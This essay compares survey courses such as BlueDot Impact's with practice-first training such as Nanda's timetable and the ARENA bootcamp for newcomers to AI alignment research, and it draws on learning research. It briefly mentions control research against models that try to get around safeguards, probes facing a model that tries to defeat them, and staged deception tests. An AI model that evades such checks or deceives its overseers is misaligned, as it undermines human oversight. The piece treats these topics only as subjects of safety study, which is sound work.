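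A newcomer who had learned only the earlier version of interpretability might have spent 2025 trying to explain every part of a network, when Nanda was more interested in whether a simple tool could do a useful job. But Nanda had specialised in interpretability, and he found out what was wrong with his expectations by working on it. Someone who took a survey course in 2021 and then stopped reading would have been out of date on every agenda. A survey probably has a more lasting benefit in showing people what else exists and where they might go if their own agenda disappoints them.

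Other agendas have gained or lost favor for different reasons. Hubinger told McLean that theoretical work had been reasonable when there were no highly capable general models to experiment on, but that the best work was now all empirical. Control research develops safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. In October 2024 Jones was considering dropping it from BlueDot Impact's courses, partly because good introductory readings were scarce and participants could easily pick it up later, but BlueDot Impact now lists it among the major open problems its technical course covers.

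### A map and the terrain

The obvious objection to survey courses is that participants can learn what each agenda assumes and who works on it without getting better at judging whether an assumption is true or a result is sound. Jones's review supports this. Participants picked up knowledge of the field very well, and most of those interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. On research taste, however, most participants went from "poor" to "okay".

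This assessment was subjective and based mainly on participants' submitted projects. Jones thought a template for project proposals had helped quite a lot, so even the modest improvement may owe more to the projects than to the survey. Jones also thought the discussions helped critical thinking somewhat, but not very directly. Hiring managers had told BlueDot Impact that many applicants lacked critical thinking, clear writing and research taste, so the course was weaker on the skills employers wanted.

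Supporters can reply that the course is meant to be only part of a newcomer's training. BlueDot Impact presents it as a step towards jobs and fellowships such as MATS, in which newcomers do research under a mentor. It also runs a separate programme in which graduates of the course work on a project with an expert. If people learn judgment by doing research, they can learn it at this later stage, and a survey course succeeds if it leads them to a suitable job or programme.

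That is a fair defence of the course as an introduction, but graduates have to decide which fellowships and mentors to apply to before they have had the practice that is supposed to teach them judgment. BlueDot Impact advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve, then "choose one and get going". It also promises more than an introduction, telling applicants that safety jobs at leading AI companies require "strategic clarity about which safety problems matter most" and that its technical course builds that clarity.

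To show that survey courses build research judgment, supporters would need to show that participants can assess an agenda the course never covered. For example, a recent graduate could read a short proposal in agent foundations, identify the assumption it depends on most, and describe a finding that would count against it. The graduate should be compared with someone who spent the same 30 hours on a single agenda. If the survey graduate does no better on the unfamiliar proposal, the course may still have helped them find a suitable job, but its breadth has not made them a better judge of research.

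## The case for practice first

People who think newcomers should begin with practice would have them spend those 30 hours running a small experiment, probably a clumsy one, and working out why the result was so different from what they predicted. On this view, judgment comes from making research decisions and seeing how they turn out. Participants in a survey course make very few of these decisions, because somebody else has picked the papers and designed the experiments. Participants also learn the results without first committing to a prediction.

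### Why Nanda puts doing before reading

In *My research process* (2025), Nanda compares research taste to a neural network that learns from examples. Taste, in his sense, includes picking a good topic, deciding whether an odd result is worth another day of work, and judging whether an experiment will be informative. Newcomers have poor taste mainly because they have seen few outcomes, and feedback on research ideas is slow.

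Since examples are scarce, Nanda wants people to learn more from each one by writing down what they expect before the result comes in, then asking afterwards whether luck, execution or judgment explains it. If they have a mentor, he wants them to guess the mentor's answer before hearing it. He also thinks it helps to see a few favourite ideas fail. People usually become confident well before they develop good intuitions, and those he mentors often start out too attached to flawed ideas. Someone who only reads could stay attached to a flawed idea for years, because nothing they do tests it.

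Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) turns this into a timetable for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that explains a network's behaviour through its internal workings. Nanda advises them to spend at most a month on the basics, mixing papers with coding, and then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project at the end of a sprint unless it looks really promising. Nanda warns academics in particular against reading for months before they write any code.

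In one early exercise, the newcomer has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs both sets through a small model, and records the average internal activity for each. The difference between the averages might be a direction inside the small model that represents happiness. To test this, the newcomer adds the difference to the small model's activity as it writes, and has another language model rate how happy the text seems. If the ratings don't rise, either the guess or the code was wrong, and the newcomer can try again the same day.

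If each throwaway project takes three days, there would be three to six of them, and Nanda recommends reviewing each one for at least an hour. He also advises trying another approach after two hours without learning anything, so each project involves many smaller decisions. A 30-hour reading course seems very unlikely to offer comparable practice in making and reviewing decisions.

Reading still has a place when practice comes first. Nanda suggests guessing a paper's methods and results before looking at them, which makes reading more like practice, although researchers publish few of their failures. He also says the strategic part of taste, such as knowing which problems matter and what others have tried, is much easier to learn from papers and experts, and this is roughly the part a survey course covers.

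A reader of the guide asked how long to spend comparing agendas before learning the basics of one. Nanda replied that a weekend project would probably teach them more about whether they wanted to do interpretability than a lot of reading would. But he said trying things would help less if they cared more about theories of change (accounts of how a line of research would make AI safer) than about fit. This is a large exception for alignment, because much of the disagreement between agendas is about theories of change.

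Newcomers were still hearing similar advice in late 2026. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 29 November, collects suggestions mainly from one-to-one conversations at EAGxOxford, a September conference for people interested in effective altruism. It summarizes the advice on getting into research as "Do things. Ideally with other people." Madeleine L's reasoning is that newcomers want to update their views as fast as possible, and they need to have views to do that. She offers all of this as possibilities to test, and a handful of conversations can't establish much. Still, the reasoning also supports some reading, because an experiment can't change the mind of someone who has no opinion about interpretability, and a survey course is a fairly quick way to form a provisional one.

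### What happens at a bootcamp

Few people would keep to Nanda's timetable on their own. Nanda recommends the exercises from ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a bootcamp in London. One participant said its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than any gain in speed. The eighth run lasted from 25 May to 26 June 2026. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well) and evaluations of language models. They spent the last week on a project of their own.

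*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant who later worked there as a teaching assistant, describes the usual day. It starts with a lecture at ten and ends at six, which leaves five and a half to six and a half hours excluding breaks. Over five weeks that comes to roughly 140 to 160 hours, about five times the length of BlueDot Impact's course. Participants program in pairs and can call a teaching assistant through a chat app. Every day they fill in a two-minute form, which ARENA uses to match them with partners they work well with.

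*How ARENA course material gets made* describes how a designer picks a concrete published result, replicates it until they understand it, and then breaks the work into exercises. One set follows a paper on how a small language model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Participants get to explore the inside of a model, but the result is already known, so if their code gives a different answer, the code is probably wrong. This is an excellent way to learn a technique, but it gives almost no practice in deciding whether the technique was worth using.

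The final project is more open. In its call for applicants to the seventh run, ARENA suggests applying the same method to another circuit (a group of parts in the network that together carry out a task) or improving the method. Participants have a week and some mentoring. In the eighth run, they also spent part of that week on careers talks and planning, though they could run another small project in a separate hackathon. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) compresses the syllabus into a two-week bootcamp called ARBOx. In its second run, participants spent three of the ten days on projects, a larger share than at ARENA.

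### What ARENA's figures measure

ARENA received 571 applications for the eighth run and made 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both numbers). Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. Twelve of these had doctorates or were working on them, and eight had already done some work or research in AI safety. ARENA asked all 26 to rate their own skills out of ten, before the first day and again on the last.

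| Week | Average self-rating before | Average self-rating after | Participants' estimate of the time to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| Language model evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

Ratings for some specific tasks rose further. Confidence in building a standard type of reinforcement learning agent went from 2.9 to 7.6. By the end, 16 of the 26 gave themselves ten out of ten for building a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models.

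These ratings are self-reported, and ARENA had no comparison group. Looking back, most participants thought their first ratings had been about right, but a significant minority thought they had underrated themselves, which would make the real gain smaller than it looks. Even so, people can usually tell whether they have built a working transformer, and 150 hours of supervised programming very likely improved their programming.

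ARENA barely measures whether the same hours improve participants' judgment about which research matters. One of the three goals of its second run was to help participants inform their own views about different alignment agendas, but the four success criteria for the eighth run are recruiting strong participants, building their skills, connecting them with the AI safety community and speeding up their careers. Eighteen of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly, but this could be because they judged research better or because they had spent a month with persuasive people. Participants repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field at lunch and dinner.

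The most revealing comments are about the evaluations week. Average confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 5.0 to 8.1, but some participants wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. They often found that the exercises gave less immediate feedback than those in earlier weeks. This is roughly what Nanda's account predicts. Participants who make a mistake implementing a known algorithm soon find out when they run the program, but a badly designed evaluation still runs without errors and produces a result.

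*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* recommends replacing most of the exercises with four one-week research sprints, arguing that the skills ARENA teaches are not what AI safety lacks most. It points out that many participants have done safety research before they arrive, and that at least four people went from the much shorter ARBOx to elite fellowships. An ARENA organiser replied that the ARBOx cases could equally show that a structured curriculum makes people better applicants. The proposal's author suspected that the four would have had a very good chance of getting the fellowships anyway.

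The organiser expected research sprints to be more effective for people who already knew the material, but doubted that enough such people would apply, since most struggle to get through it alone. In unpublished work, ARENA has also looked at what happens to applicants it turns down. Attending seemed to make a difference for borderline applicants, though the organiser conceded that having ARENA on their CV could explain it. Both sides agreed that the comparison they cared about was hard to measure. So even among people who favour practice, nobody has shown that open-ended projects teach more than exercises with known answers.

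### Machine learning first, safety afterwards

The ML Safety Scholars programme of 2022 took the practice-first order further. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran it over the summer, mostly for undergraduates. Students spent two weeks on machine learning, three on deep learning and three on safety, with programming assignments throughout, and could then do a project. Of the students who finished, 47% reported working more than 30 hours a week.

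Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, reports that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. Deep learning proved so hard that students spent only about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three. This is a drawback of teaching the technical material first, because whatever comes last loses time when earlier parts overrun. Woodside would have cut the introductory machine learning and given both deep learning and safety more time.

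In an anonymous survey that all 63 graduates had to complete to receive their final stipend, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. Woodside thought the course should have included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk. The graduates' views may have shifted because the arguments were good, or because they hadn't heard the opposing ones.

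About 29% of the graduates had earlier completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group, and Woodside found no significant link between this and their grades. With 63 people, the analysis was probably too weak to detect much, since an online machine learning course and advanced college mathematics didn't predict grades either. The grades also largely reflect technical work, which a reading group doesn't teach, so the result doesn't show that the reading was useless.

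The programme did include one assignment aimed at judgment. Students read published papers, summarised them, and named a nontrivial strength and weakness of each. They overwhelmingly liked it, and many said it made papers less intimidating. It required no laboratory or long wait for feedback, so a survey course could easily copy it.

ML4Good, which also runs bootcamps, recently tried the format with people who will never do the research themselves. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a five-day residential bootcamp in September 2026 for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals. They followed the development of an AI system from training and evaluations to agents and safeguards, and connected each stage to questions they face at work, such as whether to buy a product and where a vendor's safety claims fail. Hernandez wants such people to know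 how to read the research. Reading a result correctly is one of the three parts of research judgment, so the bootcamp aimed to teach part of that judgment directly, to people whose jobs give them a reason to be suspicious.

### Practice inside one toolkit

A newcomer who learns by doing has to start with a particular method, and every method comes with assumptions. Someone who spends a month training probes will learn how easily a probe can look better than it is. This should lead them to ask what data a team used to test a lie detector that reportedly catches 95% of lies. But they will not have tested whether probes work on a model that is trying to defeat them, or whether interpretability is the right agenda.

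An example from Nanda's own field is the work on sparse autoencoders, which are tools that try to separate a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Nanda now calls the many papers that made small improvements to them, or tried them on one task after another, a fad, including some of his own. The researchers were getting plenty of practice, and each project had a result. For a while those results taught people something, but researchers kept writing such papers after that had stopped. Newcomers are especially likely to make this mistake, because they catch up by reading and often choose topics that experienced researchers have already left.

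Defenders of practice can reply that researchers discovered the limitations by using the tools, just as Nanda lost his early hopes for interpretability by working on it. Newcomers who follow his timetable are also less likely to get stuck on one method, because they drop most projects after a week or two and soon try several. ARENA's participants work with three quite different sets of tools in three weeks.

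Trying several tools doesn't help much if they all come from the part of the field that is easiest to practise. Nanda says interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone because teaching material is plentiful, computing is cheap and feedback is quick. None of these is a reason to think interpretability will make AI safer. Agent foundations has no equivalent of the happiness experiment. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, a guide to theoretical work on minds and their design, describes the important parts of the problem as "very very neglected" by people who say they want to help. Michael Rowe, in a note on research taste, warns more generally that taste formed within a field can undervalue certain kinds of question, because grants and publications shape what looks important there.

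ARENA's timetable fits these opinions, with a week for interpretability and none for scalable oversight or agent foundations. Scalable oversight was among the topics participants most often asked ARENA to add, and one participant wondered whether interpretability should get less time now that the industry's priorities have shifted.

The replies therefore work better for methods than for agendas, because a quick experiment can't refute an agenda. A bootcamp could partly address this by asking participants to write out how the work would reduce the danger and what would have to be true for that to happen. ARENA already includes such an exercise on the first day of its evaluations week. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* generally favors the shorter ARBOx but describes the lack of this exercise as ARBOx's biggest omission.

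### When agents write the code

AI agents can now do much of what bootcamps are best at teaching. In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026) writes as a professor hiring for a new lab in November 2026. Two years earlier, agents were mediocre programmers. Now a researcher can give an agent an idea and get back a finished paper, usually a solid and rather boring one about a small advance. Such a paper used to be a respectable first publication for a doctoral student. It is also close to the project Nanda recommends to beginners without a mentor, a modest extension of someone else's work. Beginners can still learn from such a project, but an employer can no longer tell much about them from the finished paper.

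Togelius concludes that understanding matters more as agents do more of the work, because people need it to guide the agents. Togelius also thinks that skills, factual knowledge and understanding are hard to separate, so this conclusion isn't a reason for students to skip programming. Someone who has built a transformer by hand is probably better at noticing when an agent has built the wrong thing.

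ARENA has changed less than research has. For 2026 it added a chapter on alignment science, newer interpretability tools, and exercises on AI control. Participants also learned to build agents, though mainly to evaluate them. They still wrote a transformer from scratch. When ARENA asked what else they would like, agentic coding workflows were among the most frequent requests. Learning alone may be getting easier. Participants in the sixth run estimated that the interpretability week would have taken them 3.5 weeks on their own. The estimate fell to 3.2 weeks in the seventh run and 2.4 in the eighth. Better AI tutors could explain part of the drop, but the eighth group was also the most academically senior so far.

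Agents might strengthen the case for practice by making ideas faster to try. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Simple habbits to reduce AI risk*, recommends keeping a queue of tasks for agents and running even unpromising ideas before a paid allowance expires. Some of what Kendiukhov's agents found this way ended up in published papers. If an agent cuts a three-day project to half a day, four weeks have room for 40 projects instead of six. A newcomer who predicted every result and went over every failure would see far more outcomes than Nanda's timetable allows, but one who left the agents to work through the queue and skimmed the write-ups would make fewer research decisions than someone doing a single project by hand. Agents would not shorten the wait to find out whether either newcomer had picked the right agenda.

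## What learning research says about reading before doing

The argument over reading and practice depends partly on how people learn in general. Supporters of survey courses assume that reading about several agendas gives people an understanding they can use, while supporters of practice suspect that it mostly makes them feel that they understand. There seem to be no experiments on this with people entering alignment, but psychologists and education researchers have studied similar questions with physics students, medical trainees and volunteers throwing darts.

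### What experts notice

*Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) reports the best-known experiment on how experts differ from beginners. Eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 problems from a physics textbook according to how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on slopes or rotating discs, while the doctoral students grouped them by the law they depended on, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike.

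Chi and colleagues also gave two experts and two beginners three minutes each to say everything they could about topics such as inclined planes. One beginner knew a lot about inclined planes and mentioned the angle, the mass of the block and the types of friction, but brought up conservation of energy only at the very end. One expert began with the laws that might solve such a problem and the conditions under which each applies. Someone could similarly finish a survey course knowing many correct facts about interpretability methods but having little idea of when they would work.

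A beginner in alignment might classify a lie detector that reads a model's internals as interpretability, and a test that gives the model a staged opportunity to deceive as evaluations. A more experienced researcher might group the two together, because both depend on staged lies resembling real ones. If staged lies don't resemble real ones, both safeguards could fail at once.

But the physics result is less secure than its fame suggests. In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016), Mason and Singh asked 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors to sort 25 problems. They could include only seven problems from the 1981 study, because the rest are lost. Of the students who sorted those seven, 19% made a pile for inclined planes, compared with half of the undergraduates in 1981. Many introductory students sorted as well as graduate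 students did, and the professors did much better than the graduate students, whom Chi and colleagues had counted as experts.

Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, had 18 professors and 23 students sort 50 problems. Most of the variation came from a difference in sorting style unrelated to expertise. They report that, according to an informal survey of physics education researchers, most attempts to repeat the 1981 experiment fail, and that the failures don't get published. In one earlier attempt, with 94 introductory students and 20 professors, the difference between the two groups appeared only in sets of problems the researcher had designed to bring it out. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that even experts, who relied mainly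 on principles, did clearly worse when problems shared surface features.

Experts probably look for principles more than beginners do, but the change seems to be gradual and can be hard to detect even in a subject where everyone agrees on the principles. Wolf and colleagues describe a similar experiment on quantum mechanics in which the experts' groupings varied more, and the physicists marking the results sometimes preferred someone else's grouping to their own. The change is likely to be harder to detect in alignment, because its experts disagree about which assumptions matter.

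Teachers can also learn less about a student from an expert-looking answer than they used to. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) gave 60 exam problems to OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, which grouped them by topic and method of solution.

### Feeling that one understands

Readers often can't tell how well they understand something until they try to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated from one to seven how well they understood how 48 things work, including zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated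 their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the same illusion in children and in experts.

Part of the reason may be that people confuse knowing what a device is for with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. It is easy to make the same mistake about a research agenda. A participant can learn in ten minutes that debate is meant to help a person supervise a system that knows more than they do. It takes much longer to understand why a lie should be harder to defend than to expose, and what happens when a dishonest debater hides a flaw in an argument too long for the judge to check. Participants who have learned only the purpose may believe they understand debate.

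BlueDot Impact's facilitators ask participants to explain topics to one another, which should help. But Rozenblit and Keil also asked people a question with a right answer and gave them an expert's explanation to compare with their own. A participant who has had only an hour to prepare may not know which question to ask.

Trying to explain something may make people less confident in their knowledge generally, rather than showing them particular gaps, as Rozenblit and Keil thought. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found in three preregistered studies that people who had tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms. A participant who is less confident after explaining debate may therefore have become more modest about everything, without finding the step they had misunderstood.

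Watching other people can create false confidence too. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, ran six experiments with 2,225 people. In one, 193 students watched a video of an expert throwing a dart. Students who saw it 20 times expected to do better than students who saw it once, but they did no better. In another, people who had watched someone juggle became less impressed with their own progress after just holding the pins. Kardas and O'Brien don't claim that reading has the same effect as watching, so their results apply more directly to recorded talks than to papers.

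A follow-up poster by Wald (2020) may matter more for research judgment. People who had watched a successful performance 20 times were harsher about another person's failed attempt than people who had watched it once. They became more lenient after trying the task themselves. Because researchers publish few of their failures, people taking a survey course mostly read about experiments that worked. They might dismiss an agenda over a setback that anyone who had run such experiments would expect.

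### Course ratings and test scores

Students can even be wrong about which of two classes taught them more. At Harvard, Louis Deslauriers, Logan McCarty and colleagues randomly split a physics class in two. One half had a lecture while the other had an "active" class in which students had to take part, and the halves swapped for the next topic. In TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, the researchers explain that they wanted to take seriously students' complaints that they learned less in active classes. The experiment covered two semesters and almost 150 undergraduates, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. Students learned more in the active classes with either of the two instructors, but most felt they had learned more from the lectures.

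*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports the same tendency in a survey of other students, outside an experiment. In classes with little group activity, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it.

Older students may be better judges of their own learning. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial in which students switched formats, found that medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. They all had degrees and had completed a year of medical school, which might explain their better judgment. In *Using an ACTIVE teaching format versus a standard lecture format*, doctors in training scored 11 percentage points higher after active sessions but perceived no difference in how much they had gained on any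 topic. That comparison is shaky because only four or five people took the test after some of the lectures.

These results are a reason not to judge a survey course by whether participants say they learned a lot, and a weaker reason not to judge ARENA by the self-ratings it collects. The Harvard results also give some support to meeting in cohorts instead of reading the curriculum alone, since people have to take part in a discussion. But a cohort arguing about whether interpretability will arrive in time can't find out the right answer before the session ends, the way physics students can when they make a mistake in an active class.

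Course participants can now make the reading feel even easier by asking an AI system to summarise it. In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with more than 10,000 people. People learned about a topic from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it. Those who used summaries wrote sparser and less original advice, even when the core facts were the same, and other people were less likely to follow it. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the summary saving people the work of finding and combining sources. A good curriculum also saves course participants some of that work, so those who do the readings may have the same problem.

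People may not notice what they have missed. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay from April 2026, suggests that people partly count information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge. A cohort whose members have all read summaries could have a fluent discussion even if none of them could explain why an experiment supports its conclusion.

### The beginner's bubble

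A little practice can also make people overconfident. In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning describe four studies in which people learned tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. People started out fairly modest, but after a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy, because they had built elaborate, mistaken theories on very little evidence. They corrected some of these theories as they saw more cases, and their confidence levelled off for a while. In two more studies, young adults' ratings of their own financial literacy rose sharply while their knowledge grew slowly.

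Beginners' overconfidence is a problem for both survey courses and learning through practice. *Learning More Than You Can Know* found that introductory education also leads people to overestimate how much they know, and a survey course that covers interpretability for a week may stop just when participants have formed a theory of it. But participants in the zombie-diagnosis study became overconfident while learning from cases, much as supporters of practice recommend. The three to six short projects in Nanda's timetable might leave a newcomer at their most overconfident. Someone who continues will eventually meet cases that don't fit their theory, and Nanda's habit of writing down a prediction before each result would make these harder to explain away.

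### Trying a problem before reading about it

Education researchers have compared the two orders directly, at least on a small scale. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. In each comparison, some students tried to solve a problem before being taught the relevant idea, while others had the lesson first. Trying first improved results by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. If test scores follow a bell curve, this would put the average student who tried first at about the 64th percentile of those who had the lesson first. Kapur calls the method productive failure, because students usually fail at the problem but get more out of the lesson.

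The studies were mainly of secondary school and university students learning mathematics and science, according to Times Higher Education's *Using productive failure to activate deeper learning*. Tanmay Sinha told Tech & Learning that second and fifth graders did not benefit in the same way. Teaching first worked just as well for learning procedures, such as how to compute a standard deviation. Students who tried problems first did better at understanding why a procedure works and applying it to a new kind of problem.

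In a trial in a university course, students could attempt extra problems before five key lectures each semester, and about 60% did. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) reports that their pass rate was 20 percent higher than the usual 55%. This sounds more impressive than the average result, but it is weaker evidence because the students volunteered for the extra work, and people who do that are probably more likely to pass anyway.

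Research on worked examples appears to support reading before doing. A worked example is a problem with its full solution written out, and beginners often learn more from studying several of these than from solving the same problems themselves. John Sweller, the psychologist most associated with this research, argues that working memory is limited, so a beginner who is searching for a solution has little attention left to notice why it works. As people gain experience, the advantage shrinks and can reverse, because the written steps repeat what they already know.

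The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Students in the productive failure studies always got the lesson in the end, whereas studies of worked examples often compare them with solving problems with little explanation. Worked examples suit someone who can't yet make a sensible attempt, or who needs to learn a method with settled steps. Trying first suits someone who knows enough to produce a few bad solutions and needs to understand why they are bad, as long as a good explanation follows. Researchers still argue about the cases in between, particularly difficult material with many parts to keep in mind at once.

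ARENA's exercises make sense given this evidence, because implementing a transformer is largely a procedure and participants have a teaching assistant and a known answer. The evidence for Nanda's advice to start projects early is more mixed, because newcomers who fail at something may not learn what they missed unless they have a mentor to tell them. The studies also don't support skipping the reading, since every student in them was taught the lesson at some point.

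Learning research suggests a small change to survey courses. Before reading about debate, participants could spend 20 minutes designing a way to check the work of a system that knows more than they do. Most would probably suggest having a second AI check the first, and would then run into the problem that both could make the same mistake. They would start the reading already knowing what debate has to overcome. People who have never heard how a language model is trained would do better to start with an example.

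### When experience can be trusted

Practice is also supposed to build intuition, which is a large part of what researchers mean by taste. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professionals' intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions were often wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus among researchers that such expertise develops only under certain conditions.

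Kahneman and Klein's conditions are an environment regular enough to contain reliable clues, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units can meet these conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before a blood test showed it, though at first they couldn't say how. Stock pickers don't meet them, since any reliable public clue would already be reflected in the price. Long-term political forecasters don't meet them either. In a study by Philip Tetlock, experienced experts made no better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

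Confidence doesn't help tell these cases apart, because an intuition from long experience feels the same as a guess. A person can also be an expert at one task and not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. For example, an auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but bad at spotting fraud. Nanda makes the same point when he warns readers about his own strategic opinions.

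Kahneman and Klein don't discuss alignment, but interpreting results is the part of alignment research that comes closest to meeting their conditions for skilled intuition. A researcher who suspects that a probe has learned to detect something irrelevant, such as answer length, can often test this the same day. Someone who has caught this mistake 20 times will probably be quicker to suspect it in another team's paper. However, the feedback is useful only to the extent that the test is realistic.

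Choosing a question within an agenda is harder to learn from experience, because the feedback is slow and some of it may be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients on a ward would get typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease to them. A milder version of this could happen in research if a respected scientist calls a topic promising, students and funding follow, and the resulting papers make the scientist look right. Perhaps this helped prolong the fad for sparse autoencoders.

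Choosing between research agendas meets neither condition. If it takes five years to find out whether an agenda was worth pursuing, a researcher would see six outcomes in a 30-year career, whereas a chess master learns to recognise at least 50,000 patterns. Even from those six, the researcher would mostly learn whether the work made progress, because nobody can yet check whether it would control a system far more capable than today's.

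Practice therefore helps little with choosing a research agenda, and newcomers have to rely on explicit arguments about what each agenda assumes, which a survey course can teach. They may still choose badly, because Tetlock's experts also knew plenty of arguments and still forecast poorly. A survey course that took this into account would teach participants to treat their choice as tentative, however convincing it feels.

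Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, an exercise that does not depend on feedback. A team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. A premortem would add almost nothing to the length of a survey course, and the one-page plans that BlueDot Impact's participants write in the last unit would be a good place to use it.

### From physics problems to research agendas

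Most people in these experiments were students or volunteers, and the tasks took minutes or weeks. People in alignment courses are usually adults who chose to be there, and many have degrees. The medical students judged their own learning more accurately, which is a reason to expect alignment participants to be misled less often than Harvard undergraduates. The illusion of explanatory depth probably generalizes better to them, since researchers have found it in experts as well as beginners, and the way an agenda would reduce danger is more complicated than the way a zipper works.

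Trying a problem before being taught how to solve it should help alignment students when someone can explain afterwards what was wrong with their attempt. A facilitator can do this for statistics, how a probe works, and many known objections to debate, but not for which agenda to join, because no facilitator knows the answer. The research on sorting problems applies least to alignment, since its results are hard to reproduce even in physics, where every problem being sorted has a solution.

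Most of the people in these studies also had nothing at stake. Someone about to spend two years on an agenda has good reason to check their understanding more carefully than a volunteer explaining how a can opener works. But a job offer, new friends or a favourite facilitator may also bias them towards one answer, and none of these experiments included such influences.

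## Exercises for comparing rival agendas

Survey courses cover several agendas within a few weeks, which gives participants material to compare. Whether they learn from it depends on what the course has them do. In *A Time for Telling* (1998), the psychologists Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford had some college students look for patterns in simplified, contrasting results from classic memory experiments, while others summarised a text about the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture. The students who had worked with the results were later much better at predicting the outcome of a new experiment. Students who worked with the results twice but never heard the lecture did poorly.

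*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combines the results of many such experiments. Students who compared cases generally learned more than students who studied cases one at a time or had ordinary lessons. Comparison helped more when the teacher asked students to look for similarities and explained the underlying principle afterwards. It also helped more when the material was visual, such as a diagram, and when the test came straight away. The last two conditions suggest that comparison would help less in a course made of essays, whose participants may not choose an agenda until months later.

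The cases for rival agendas have to answer the same questions before participants can compare them, and in a reading list they rarely do. If one week's blog post explains how debate would work and the next week's reports what somebody found inside a network, a participant has nothing to compare. Putting the same questions to everyone helps. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean asked all 17 experts a standard list of questions, so a reader can compare Hubinger's answers with Cotra's. He avoided technical detail and asked how each argument fitted into the larger picture.

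Schwartz and Bransford's students also had a lecturer who knew why the experiments turned out as they did, but no facilitator can end the meeting by saying which agenda is right.

### What participants do in the meetings

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) sets out, minute by minute, what cohorts did in the alignment course that began that March. Before the meeting on scalable oversight, each participant studied one approach. In the meeting, they paired up with someone who had studied a different one and explained their own for seven minutes without notes, since recalling something helps people remember it. Then they swapped roles. For the next 20 minutes, a few of them told the whole group what their partner's approach was, how it helped people supervise AI, why it might not work, and how much it would achieve at best. The partner said whether the summary was accurate.

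These are good questions, and answering them from memory should expose some of the false confidence that comes from reading. But the partner can only check the summary against the reading, so if the reading is exaggerated, both people will believe the exaggeration.

All the approaches in that exercise also belonged to scalable oversight. No activity in the seven meetings before the project phase involved comparing one agenda with another. The plan introduces interpretability by noting that scalable oversight still leaves doubt about whether a model is deceptive. This is one of the main arguments between the two agendas, but participants heard it as the reason for moving to the next topic. They could have spent ten minutes discussing how a supporter of scalable oversight would answer it.

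The interpretability meeting included a short exercise in doubting a result. Participants spent seven minutes browsing features, the recognisable concepts that Anthropic's researchers believed they had found inside a small model. They looked for one that was especially interesting, or whose interpretation by the researchers seemed wrong or incomplete. They spent most of the rest of the meeting recalling what the papers had claimed.

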